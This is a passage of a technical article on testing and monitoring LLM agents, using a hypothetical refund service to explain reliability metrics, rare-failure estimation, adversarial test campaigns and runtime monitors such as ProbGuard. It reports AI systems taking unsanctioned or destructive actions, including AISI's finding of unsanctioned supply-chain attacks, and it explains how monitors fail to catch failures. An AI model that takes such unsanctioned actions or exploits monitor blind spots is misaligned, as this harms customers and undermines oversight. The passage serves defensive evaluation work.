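Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour and that tests of the success rate had none, but the experiment doesn't support this comparison. Nobody had made any of the agents worse, and their success rate stayed at 100%, so a test of the success rate correctly found no drop. The 86% is apparently the share of comparisons in which the fingerprint test found a difference. Without a known change to detect, its correct detections can't be distinguished from its false alarms. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation.

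The reported saving of 100% is even harder to accept. It comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones, but under AgentAssay's own theory, detecting a regression requires runs of the new version. Most of the runs were also very short, with GPT-5.2 averaging 112 tokens (words or fragments of words) per run, so the results are weak evidence about services that make 20 tool calls per case.

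T² compares only averages. If the old version makes 20 tool calls in every case and the new one makes 10 in half of them and 30 in the rest, the average is unchanged. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this change because it measures the largest gap between the two versions' cumulative distributions. Here, half of the new version's cases use 10 calls or fewer and none of the old version's do, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

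When cases share state, a permutation test is often the safest choice. The tester calculates any measure of difference between the two sets of worlds, repeatedly shuffles the version labels among the worlds, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. The number of worlds limits how strong the evidence can be. With three worlds per version, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result in one direction has a 5% probability of arising by chance. With four per version, there are 70 ways, and the probability is 1.4%.

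A significant difference is a reason to inspect the runs, but it may reflect a harmless change, such as a shorter greeting. A general fingerprint could also miss the precedent loop, as an anomaly search could, so the shop should add its own indicators to the list of features.

### Every attempt, or at least one

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds on all of k attempts with probability pᵏ (called pass^k) and on at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (called pass@k). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

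Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. A customer gets one answer, so pass^k is closer to what a shop needs. For unwanted behaviour, the useful measure is the chance of at least one occurrence in k runs, because one may be enough to cause harm. If the decision agent wrongly approves a certain request 10% of the time and customers can resubmit it, five attempts give them a 41% chance of a refund.

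Both quantities depend on how success is spread over the tasks. Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with.

| | Agent A: succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds on all of 8 attempts | 17% | 80% |
| Succeeds on at least one of 8 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Retrying would fix most of Agent A's failures and none of Agent B's. With Agent B, however, engineers can identify the failing tasks and send them to a person.

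Real agents get the same result every time on some tasks and mixed results on others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 46%, but it failed 77 tasks every time and completed 44 every time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58%, fifth among the models, but ranked second for completing a task in all 20 attempts, with an estimated 47%. If Astra had had a 58% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been about 0.002%. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of tasks at least once, but only an estimated 18% every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages. On one group of its tasks, Astra's scores for "all three attempts" and "at least one of three" were equal, so it must have completed each of those tasks every time or never.

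Estimating pass^k reliably takes many more than k attempts. With c successes in n attempts, the standard unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to 8 successes in 10 attempts with k at 8, and interprets the resulting 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. The estimate is correct on average, but with only ten attempts it is too variable to be useful. It would have been 0% with 7 successes, 20% with 9 and 100% with 10. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for pass@k, which is one minus the share of sets that contain only failures.

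Averages can mislead in the same way when worlds differ. A 10% rate of bad approvals could mean that every world settles at 10%, or that nine worlds in ten stay at 1% while the tenth collapses and reaches 91%. The second pattern resembles the sudden collapse that Shao and colleagues observed, and testers who see it need to find what triggers it. The intraclass correlation distinguishes the two patterns, since it would be close to 0 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Testers should publish the result for each world as well as the average.

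### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that the testers ran. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a stability that agents lack. Agents can acquire new subagents after certification, for example, and their stored state keeps changing. For the refund service, these changes should trigger a retest:

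| Change | What it could alter | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a supplier's silent update | Unprompted mistakes, reliance on precedent, use of tools | Everything, including long simulations in which the new model writes its own notes |
| Prompt | How the decision agent weighs policy against precedent | Paired cases and prepared note stores |
| Tool or its description | Which tool an agent chooses and how it reacts to errors | Cases that use the tool, with injected faults |
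| Memory: format, retrieval or deletion rules | The strength of the feedback, b | Prepared note stores, then long simulations |
| Partner agents | Handoffs, shared conventions and checks on one another | The whole system, since separate tests would miss the interaction |
| No declared change, but a changed store | The state from which each case starts | Recent cases with a copy of the current store |

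Even small changes to memory deserve suspicion, because the reanalysis by Asadolahi and colleagues suggested that the number of memories an agent retrieves may change b considerably.

The shop can run many of these retests with fewer cases by choosing conditions that exaggerate the effect. In the earlier example, the shop replaced a model with b at 0.38 with one at 0.9, and their error rates on the old model's notes were 1.6% and 2.5%. Telling those rates apart takes about 4,400 cases per version. If both models read a prepared store in which 20% of past cases were bad approvals, the rates are 8.6% and 19%, and about 170 cases per version are enough. The shop should prepare several such stores, because cases that read the same store are correlated.

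This test takes little compute and can show that b has risen, but it gives only a rough forecast of the settled error rate, which a long simulation measures directly. With 5,000 cases on the 20% store and 5,000 on an empty one, the interval for b around an estimate of 0.9 runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The settled error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 23%.

To handle changes that nobody declares, Richard and colleagues recommend giving evidence defined expiry conditions and making someone responsible for them. A condition can be a fixed date, which is easy to administer, or a limit on the system's state. For example, if bad precedents never made up more than 5% of retrieved records in the test worlds, the results expire when the share exceeds 5% in the live service. The shop can detect this only by monitoring the service.

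### Many comparisons at once

A retest of the refund service might compare 20 indicators. If nothing has changed and the indicators are independent, testing each at the 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. AgentAssay fails a whole test suite if any one test fails, so without a correction for multiple comparisons it would block most harmless releases tested this way.

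The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which AgentAssay uses, gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons and a significance level of 0.05, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't significant.

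Besides the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports rule-breaking rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). The five models make ten pairs. If each model had 475 independent runs, three of the ten differences would be significant at the 5% level when tested individually, but only the largest, between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

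Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. With 20 comparisons, the strictest test has a significance level of 0.25%, and distinguishing 1% from 2% at that level takes about 4,400 independent cases per version, compared with 2,300 at 5%. The shop can avoid most of this increase by naming one or two indicators in advance as grounds for blocking a release, such as out-of-policy payments and wrongful refusals. It can treat differences in the other indicators as provisional and check them on fresh runs.

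Combining all the indicators into a single score would also leave only one comparison, but changes in opposite directions could then cancel out. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in browsing and office work. In simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, and a customer who gives Astra access to a code repository needs to know about the supply-chain attacks.

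## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Five of the models in AISI's hacking challenge took no unsanctioned action in their 44 runs. That doesn't make their true rate zero. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent runs, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

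Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 44 runs it gives 6.8% (the exact figure is 6.6%), so the five models' average rate could still be as high as one run in 15.

Suppose the refund service's worst failure is sending one customer's home address to another. A program can check for this by comparing each reply with the customer records, so the shop doesn't need an error-prone judge.

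| Clean test cases | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks at that rate, with 5,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every two days |
| 3 million | One in a million | One every 200 days |

To bound the leak rate at one in a million, a test needs about three million cases without a leak, or 60 million tool calls. A single leak during the test would raise the bound to 1.6 in a million. Even if the true rate were one in a million, the service would have an 84% chance of at least one leak in a year, because it handles about 1.8 million cases a year. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean over 2,500 failures a day.

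### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling replaces the real agent with an altered one that fails more often. Testers run the altered agent n times, check each run for the failure, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely that run would have been with the real agent. Let P(x) be the probability of run x under the real agent and Q(x) its probability under the altered one, and let h(x) be 1 if the run contains the failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

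p̂ = (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

If altering the agent makes a failing run 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence of that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered agent can produce every failing run that the real one can.

The environment's responses have the same probabilities with either model, so they cancel out of P(x)/Q(x), and testers need only the probabilities the two models assign to the model-written text. But small differences between the models multiply over a run. If their probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction on each of 50 words, P(x)/Q(x) changes by a factor of about 117.

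Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful replies from small open models. They first showed that one reply per request is too few. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74% of them. Some of that increase may come from errors by the model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless.

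The altered model is the original model with a shift added to its internal activity as it writes. The shift is the difference between the model's average activity on unsafe and safe examples. The original model can also be mixed in, so that every reply it could give remains possible. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, the reference estimates used 10,000 replies per request, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at a rate of one in 10,000. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rarer failures.

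Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining the model to favour the event while penalising large departures from the original model. The main events they tested were simple, such as a certain word appearing in the next 50. They could calculate accurate reference values for these events because a model gives an exact probability for every word at every step, even when it picks another. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 15 of the reference value, using 128 samples after training.

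Counting the compute used for training, the method was typically more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for single words with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million. For three words in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient, and plain sampling was more efficient for the more common combinations. No comparable reference values exist for failures such as an agent deleting important data, so nobody has verified estimates this small for realistic failures.

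An importance-sampling estimate can also look precise and be wrong. Suppose the refund service leaks addresses by two routes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in a million. The altered agent leaks by the first route in 10% of runs but by the second in only one run in 100,000. About 99% of the time, a test of 1,000 runs would contain about 100 leaks by the first route and none by the second. The estimate would then be 0.6 in a million, with a small error margin, when the true rate is 1 in a million. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single leak by the second route would carry so much weight that the estimate would jump to about 41 in a million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but the shop runs only one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot use weights from observed runs to certify that the altered agent covers the unobserved routes.

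### Splitting a failure into stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into stages that are each common enough to measure. Suppose a leak requires the intake agent to attach another customer's file (A₁), the decision agent to overlook this (A₂) and the reply to quote the address in the file (A₃). Then

P(leak) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(A₃ | A₁, A₂).

The shop runs 10,000 ordinary cases, and the intake agent attaches the wrong file in 100 of them. Engineers save the complete state of those 100 cases, including the notes and tool results, and restart each one 100 times with fresh random draws. In 200 of these 10,000 continuations, the decision agent overlooks the mistake. The engineers restart each of those 200 states 50 times, and 50 of the 10,000 new continuations leak the address. The estimated probability of a leak is 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200, or one in a million.

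If all the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 29 million cases to match that precision. The true error is larger because everything after the first stage came from only 100 cases.

The second and third factors must be measured on cases that really passed the earlier stages. Suppose the shop instead plants randomly chosen wrong files and finds that the decision agent overlooks 2% of them. But the intake agent's real mistakes may mostly involve customers who share a name, and the decision agent may overlook half of those. The leak rate would then be 25 in a million.

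Many failures have no obvious stages. Adaptive multilevel splitting handles these by scoring how close each run has come to failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts the method to language models. A program might keep the higher-scoring half of a population of runs, replace the rest with varied copies of the runs it kept, and repeat until the runs it keeps are failures. Each round halves the estimated probability of failure, so 20 rounds give an estimate of about one in a million.

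A poor score can make splitting less precise than plain sampling. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that scores which ignore timers don't help when a failure depends on unlikely timing, such as a record reaching the refund service's store late. Liu and colleagues measured the score's effect on a small story-writing model, using one opening that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Their method groups half-written stories by how likely they seem to turn toxic, copies stories from the rarer groups, and divides each group's probability among its copies. The estimate is correct on average whatever the grouping, but its precision varies widely. The best grouping, which first used the model's internal activity and later a toxicity score, was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Random grouping was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.18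 times as many, and 91% of its estimates were zero.

Even with the best grouping, single estimates averaged 12.9 in a million with a standard deviation of 20 in a million. Liu and colleagues report that this average is within 4.2% of the reference value, but the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. In the same test, Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 37 in a million, compared with about 29 in a million for plain sampling on the same budget. A competing group ran that comparison on one story opening, but a gain of 10 to 20 times clearly doesn't hold for every task.

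Splitting works better than importance sampling when testers later widen the definition of failure, as the shop might after a clerk notices a new kind of leak. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, estimates from their saved stories stayed within 15% of the reference value, while estimates from two methods aimed at the original definition were about 60% too low.

The best estimator also depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. On tiny models with one to four layers, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method equalled or beat an older method when both errors counted equally. The older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted much more. The shop would probably accept some overestimation of how often addresses leak.

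### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Test runs without a failure can still contain information about rare failures. One request may have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a leak and another a one-in-a-thousand chance, but a single run of each would almost certainly show no leak. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of failure for every test request and extrapolates from the highest values.

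They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For each of the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer requests. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a line through these two points extends that pattern to each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

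In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer each request with one particular harmful sentence. They then used the probabilities from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts missed by an average factor of about 50 and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test requests, missed by an average factor of 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Forecasts were more accurate for the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 replies would contain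 the sentence. When made from 1,000 test requests, these missed by an average factor of 20.

In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team sampled whole replies and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. But sampling 100 replies per request reveals little about probabilities far below 1%, so to find its riskiest cases the shop would need to run each case many times or use importance sampling. The fitted line also depends on just ten requests, and applying it to live requests means assuming that they come from the same distribution as the test requests.

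### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to find plausible failures. Researchers developed it to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system and later applied it to self-driving cars. In a simulator, a program controls the system's surroundings, such as another aircraft's manoeuvres or a pedestrian's movements, and learns which disturbances bring the system closer to a collision.

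At each step t, the program chooses a disturbance dₜ, which adds log P(dₜ) to its score for the run. This term is close to zero for ordinary events and strongly negative for unlikely ones. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with its distance from failure. The program therefore learns first to cause failures, and then to cause them by the most likely path, which has the largest Σ log P(dₜ).

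In the refund service, one path to a leak might combine two customers with the same name (one case in 200), a timeout on the tracking page (one in 50) and two cases handled at the same moment (one in 1,000). If these events are independent, the path has a probability of one in ten million. Another path, through a corrupted database record, might have a probability of one in a billion. The search would rank the first path higher, and it is also the better one for engineers to fix.

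The probability of the likeliest path found by the search is a lower limit on the total leak rate, provided that the simulator's probabilities are right and the events on that path always cause a leak. The total rate can be much higher because other paths can also cause leaks. For example, if the path has 500 variants, such as timeouts in other tools, and each is half as likely, the total rate is about 250 times the probability of that one path.

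*ProbeLLM* (2026) also uses earlier results to choose each test of a language model, but its aim is to find failure modes, which are recurring patterns of failure with a common cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the idea to agents that modify code, browse websites and work in a terminal. Knowing that ten failures share one cause helps an engineer fix them, but it doesn't show how often live users will trigger that cause.

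In *CART* (2026), adaptive search usually produced a higher failure rate than replaying a stored set of prompts, particularly for DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models. Claude remained comparatively robust. These rates describe the requests the search selected, and *CART* warns that the share of tests devoted to each kind of failure "is not an estimate of real-world prevalence". Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to matter in use, and miss others because it looks in the wrong place.

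### When runs affect one another

The rule of three applies to independent runs. Suppose the shop's 3,000 clean cases come from 60 simulated worlds of 50 cases each, and a leak depends on something that all the cases in a world share, such as a faulty customer index. The shop then has only 60 independent trials, and the rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of worlds with leaks.

Dependence between failures also affects how they are spread over time at a given rate. At one leak per million cases, the shop should expect about 1.8 leaks a year. If they occur separately, most years will contain at least one. If they come in batches of 100, because one agent stores a faulty lookup and others reuse it, a batch will occur about once in 55 years. The shop could run the service for a decade without a leak and then expose 100 customers in a day.

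Feedback makes the rate itself change. Suppose leaked addresses enter the notes and later replies copy them, with the same strength b as in the precedent loop. Clean cases that each began with an empty store limit only the rate of unprompted leaks, to 3/n. The settled rate can be as high as

3 / [n(1 − b)].

With 3,000 clean cases and b at 0.9, that is 1%, or 50 leaks a day instead of five. The shop can't estimate b from clean cases either, because they leave no leaked addresses in the notes for later replies to copy. It needs to test with note stores prepared to contain leaked addresses.

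### Failures outside the sample

With plain sampling, where the shop draws its 3,000 cases at random from live traffic, the 0.1% bound covers every cause of a leak, including causes nobody has imagined. For example, if one request in 10,000 uses a gift card and every such request leaks an address, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no gift-card requests 74% of the time. The shop would then have a leak every two days, but that leak rate of 0.01% is still within the bound. The faster methods partly lose this coverage of unknown causes.

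A much lower estimate from one of the other methods could leave out those leaks entirely. Splitting by the three stages above would miss them if gift cards bypass the intake agent, and a line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the sample would also miss them. The shop should therefore report the plain bound alongside any estimate from a faster method. It should also check that its test cases are a random sample of live traffic, because 3,000 clean cases written by its own staff can't be used to bound the failure rate in live traffic.

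### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate under ordinary use is an average over the requests customers send. Suppose a certain wording makes the service leak an address half the time, and one customer request in ten million uses it. Customers would cause a leak this way about once in 11 years, but an attacker who knows the wording would need two attempts on average.

Such wordings may not be hard to find. Angell and colleagues report that even rewording a request with no intent to attack can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An attacker can also keep resubmitting a wording that rarely works, as customers can with refund requests, so a low measured rate does not guarantee security. A hard limit, such as denying the agents access to other customers' addresses, holds regardless of what the attacker writes.

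Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same restriction. Their simulated adversaries did not change their requests in response to the model's refusals. Real attackers can adapt in this way, which shifts the distribution of requests towards whatever works and raises the measured failure rate even though the model has not changed.

Tests with adaptive attackers can still produce useful numbers if the shop counts whole attack campaigns. Suppose 20 testers or attack programs, working separately, each get 500 attempts and may learn from every reply. If six obtain an address, the shop can report that 30% of campaigns succeeded within 500 attempts, with a 95% interval of 15% to 52%. It should also report how many attempts the successful campaigns needed, what the attackers knew about the system and which tools they had. To find out whether a repair has made the service harder to attack, the shop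 can run the campaigns again with the same budget and let the attackers adapt to the repaired version, because replaying the six successful attacks would show only whether the repair stops those six.

If all 20 campaigns fail, the shop has 20 clean trials, even though the attackers made 10,000 attempts. The upper bound is about 14% of campaigns. This bound applies to attackers with the same skill, access and budget as the testers the shop hired, and the person who eventually attacks the service will not be a random draw from that group.

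## Monitoring behaviour after deployment

The shop's release tests go out of date as the refund service's notes, customers and models change. Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence about such a system can come only from its use, so the decision to deploy it becomes "a continuing act". To collect that evidence, the shop needs a behavioural monitor, a process that computes indicators from the running system and raises an alarm or intervenes.

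| Stage | Example from the refund service |
|---|---|
| Logged events | The decision agent retrieves records 812 and 977, approves the case and writes record 1,204. The payment agent pays $38 |
| State | Order confirmed, refund paid, one retrieved approval known to have broken the policy |
| Indicator | Share of audited cases in which the service paid against the policy |
| Alarm | A running score based on that share crosses a limit |
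| Response | Software stops the decision agent from writing to the store, and a clerk reviews recent cases |

Each stage discards information that later stages can't recover. As in a simulation, the log has to show which records the decision agent retrieved. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework written at the bank Barclays, logs three kinds of event: an agent's internal steps (such as reading memory), its actions, and its exchanges with other agents or people. Ordinary software monitoring mainly covers actions, so it would miss the memory reads that drive the precedent loop.

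### Checking a rule while the service runs

Runtime verification compares the events of a running system with a formally stated rule. For example, when the operations manager reverses an approval, the note store should delete the record of it promptly, so that it stops serving as precedent:

always (approval reversed → record deleted within 10 minutes)

A small program starts a ten-minute countdown for each reversal. It cancels the countdown if the deletion appears in the log in time, and raises an alarm otherwise. The program needs almost no computing power and no training data, and it never gives a false alarm if the log is accurate. The service handles about 35 cases in ten minutes, so a record deleted on time can influence only about 35 later decisions.

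The rule does not cover approvals that had already followed the bad record and left records of their own. The shop also cannot write a similar rule against out-of-policy approvals themselves, because no logged event distinguishes them from legitimate ones.

An alarm can also come too late to stop an action. In an example from *MI9*, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request. Unless the payment tool holds the transfer until the manager approves it, the alarm comes after the money has been sent.

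### AgentGuard: a model that learns during use

To warn of a failure before it happens, a monitor needs some model of what usually comes next. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds this model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′ | s, u) of reaching state s′ from state s after action u, and rewards for progress. Developers define the states and actions by hand. AgentGuard counts the logged transitions, updates the probabilities and sends the updated model to Storm, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state.

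Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. AgentGuard computes the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of steps to finish. Developers set thresholds for these values, and crossing one can trigger a response, such as ending a run that seems to be stuck in a loop.

Because these are a maximum and a minimum, they describe the best choices the agent could make, not the choices it usually makes. Suppose one tool leads to a fix 90% of the time and another only 20%, and the agent picks the worse tool in nine cases out of ten. The maximum probability of success is 90%, but the agent will succeed only 27% of the time. To forecast actual behaviour, a developer has to include how often the agent takes each action, which AgentGuard's logs contain.

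Koohestani calls the work a proof of concept and does not report its accuracy, lead time or computational overhead. Rechecking the whole model could require a lot of computation for complex agents, and Koohestani leaves support for multi-agent systems to future work.

### ProbGuard: a model learned in advance

ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, reduces an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts. It learns the probabilities of moving from one situation to another before deployment, then keeps them fixed. Its model is a Markov chain, which does not represent actions separately, so the probabilities already reflect how the agent tends to act. ProbGuard uses them to calculate the chance that a run will stay safe until it ends. If a robot with the stove on leaves the kitchen with probability 0.2, and then stays away too long with probability 0.7, the chance of remaining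 safe is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%.

ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt that describes the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The researchers tested both interventions on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

Even a monitor that stops runs at random will prevent some accidents, but it will also keep the agent from finishing some of its tasks. The last column below shows the unsafe rate that random stopping would produce for the same number of completed tasks.

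| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but random stopping would have cut them by 82% with the same loss of completed tasks. The most impressive result came from the warning, which cut unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Random stopping that kept as many tasks would have cut far fewer unsafe runs.

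The researchers measured lead time in a driving simulator, where the system under test did not use a language model. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard warned of all seven violations and gave no false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios. Its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead. The longest reported lead, 38.66 seconds, came with θ at 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the longer lead doesn't show better prediction.

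Even the result at 0.3, with no false alarms in the six safe scenarios, is weak evidence. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

ProbGuard adds little computing overhead while the system runs because it calculates the probabilities for every state beforehand and looks them up. It takes under 50 milliseconds per decision for household tasks and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

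Learning the probabilities accurately is harder. The researchers used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but by their own analysis, it takes between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving domain to estimate the chance of a violation to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A 10-point margin would be too wide for the shop, which needs to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 10% one.

ProbGuard also adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the domain's rules allow, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible successors and the agent left it 30 times without reaching the unsafe one, the estimate for that transition is 1/33, or 3%, which alone exceeds the shop's 2% limit.

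### When the learned state omits the cause

Suppose the shop builds a monitor like ProbGuard that tracks three facts about each case: whether the order is confirmed, whether the agent has approved the refund and whether the money has gone out. The shop trains it on runs that begin with an empty store, and it then gives every new case a 99% chance of staying within the policy. Once the live service has settled at a 10% error rate, the true chance is 90%, but the monitor still calculates 99% because none of its three facts has changed. With θ at 0.95, it would never raise an alarm.

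If half the training runs came from an old store, the monitor would instead give every case a 94.5% chance and raise an alarm on all of them, including those on the first day, when nothing is wrong. More training runs would make either wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers errors in estimating the probabilities, but not errors from a badly chosen state.

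The shop can look for a missing cause by grouping live cases by the age of the store. If the same state leads to a bad approval in 1% of early cases and 6% of later ones, something outside the state affects the outcome. Adding a fact to the state, such as "at least one retrieved approval broke the policy", might fix this, but someone would then have to audit past approvals to find the ones that broke the policy.

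### Detecting a rise in the error rate

The shop can monitor the error rate without modelling its causes. Suppose clerks label cases as they come in, the normal rate of bad approvals is p₀ = 1%, and the shop wants to hear quickly about a lasting rise to p₁ = 3%. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score, as Wald's sequential test does, but never lets it fall below zero:

S ← max(0, S + x)

where x is ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, for a bad approval and ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204, for any other case. One bad approval outweighs about 54 sound cases. At the normal rate the score keeps sinking back to zero, and at 3% it climbs by an average of 0.0132 per case. The floor matters because without it a long good period would build up a large negative score, which would delay the alarm when the service got worse.

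With the alarm threshold at ln(100,000), or 11.5, the mean delay after a rise to 3% is about

11.5 / 0.0132 ≈ 875 labelled cases.

The average gap between false alarms is at least 100,000 labelled cases. The delay depends on how many cases the shop labels each day. Since clerks can't label all 5,000, a 5% audit or an automated judge is more realistic.

| Labelling | Mean delay in labelled cases | Time | Bad approvals in that time | Average gap between false alarms |
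|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks check every case | 875 | 4 hours | 26 | At least 20 days |
| Clerks check 5% | 875 | 3.5 days | 525 | At least 400 days |
| Model judge checks every case | About 6,000 | 1.2 days | 180 | At least 20 days |

The last row uses the imperfect judge described earlier. Despite its errors, it detects the rise sooner than the 5% audit because it labels 20 times as many cases. But if a supplier's update raised the judge's false-flag rate from 5% to 6.5%, the share of cases flagged would rise by as much as it does when the true error rate triples. The shop should therefore have clerks check a fresh sample when the judge's results trigger an alarm.

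The test is poor at detecting small rises in the error rate. The score climbs on average only if the error rate is above about 1.8%, so a service with b at 0.38, whose error rate settles at 1.6%, might run for a long time without an alarm. A shop that cares about smaller rises can choose a lower p₁ and accept longer delays.

Both the delay and the false-alarm bound assume independent cases. If several similar requests retrieve the same bad record, bad approvals can come in groups of five consecutive cases. The average rate can still be 1%, but false alarms would then come about every 6,500 cases instead of at least 100,000 cases apart. Checking a random 5% of cases largely avoids this, because clerks would pick two or more cases from the same group of five only about 2% of the time. It doesn't remove slower dependence, such as when a store's quality varies from week to week.

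### Slow drift and legitimate change

The cumulative-sum test compares live behaviour with a fixed baseline of 1%. Many monitors instead update their baseline from recent data, because customers and products change, but this can hide a gradual rise in errors. If the shop raises an alarm only when this week's error rate exceeds last week's by 0.5 percentage points, the rate can rise without an alarm by 0.2 points a week for 45 weeks, from 1% to 10%.

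An average over the whole past is slow to reflect recent changes. AgentGuard estimates its probabilities from observed frequencies. If an event occurs at a rate of 1% for 100 days and then 3% for ten days, the overall frequency is still only 1.2%, although the rate has tripled.

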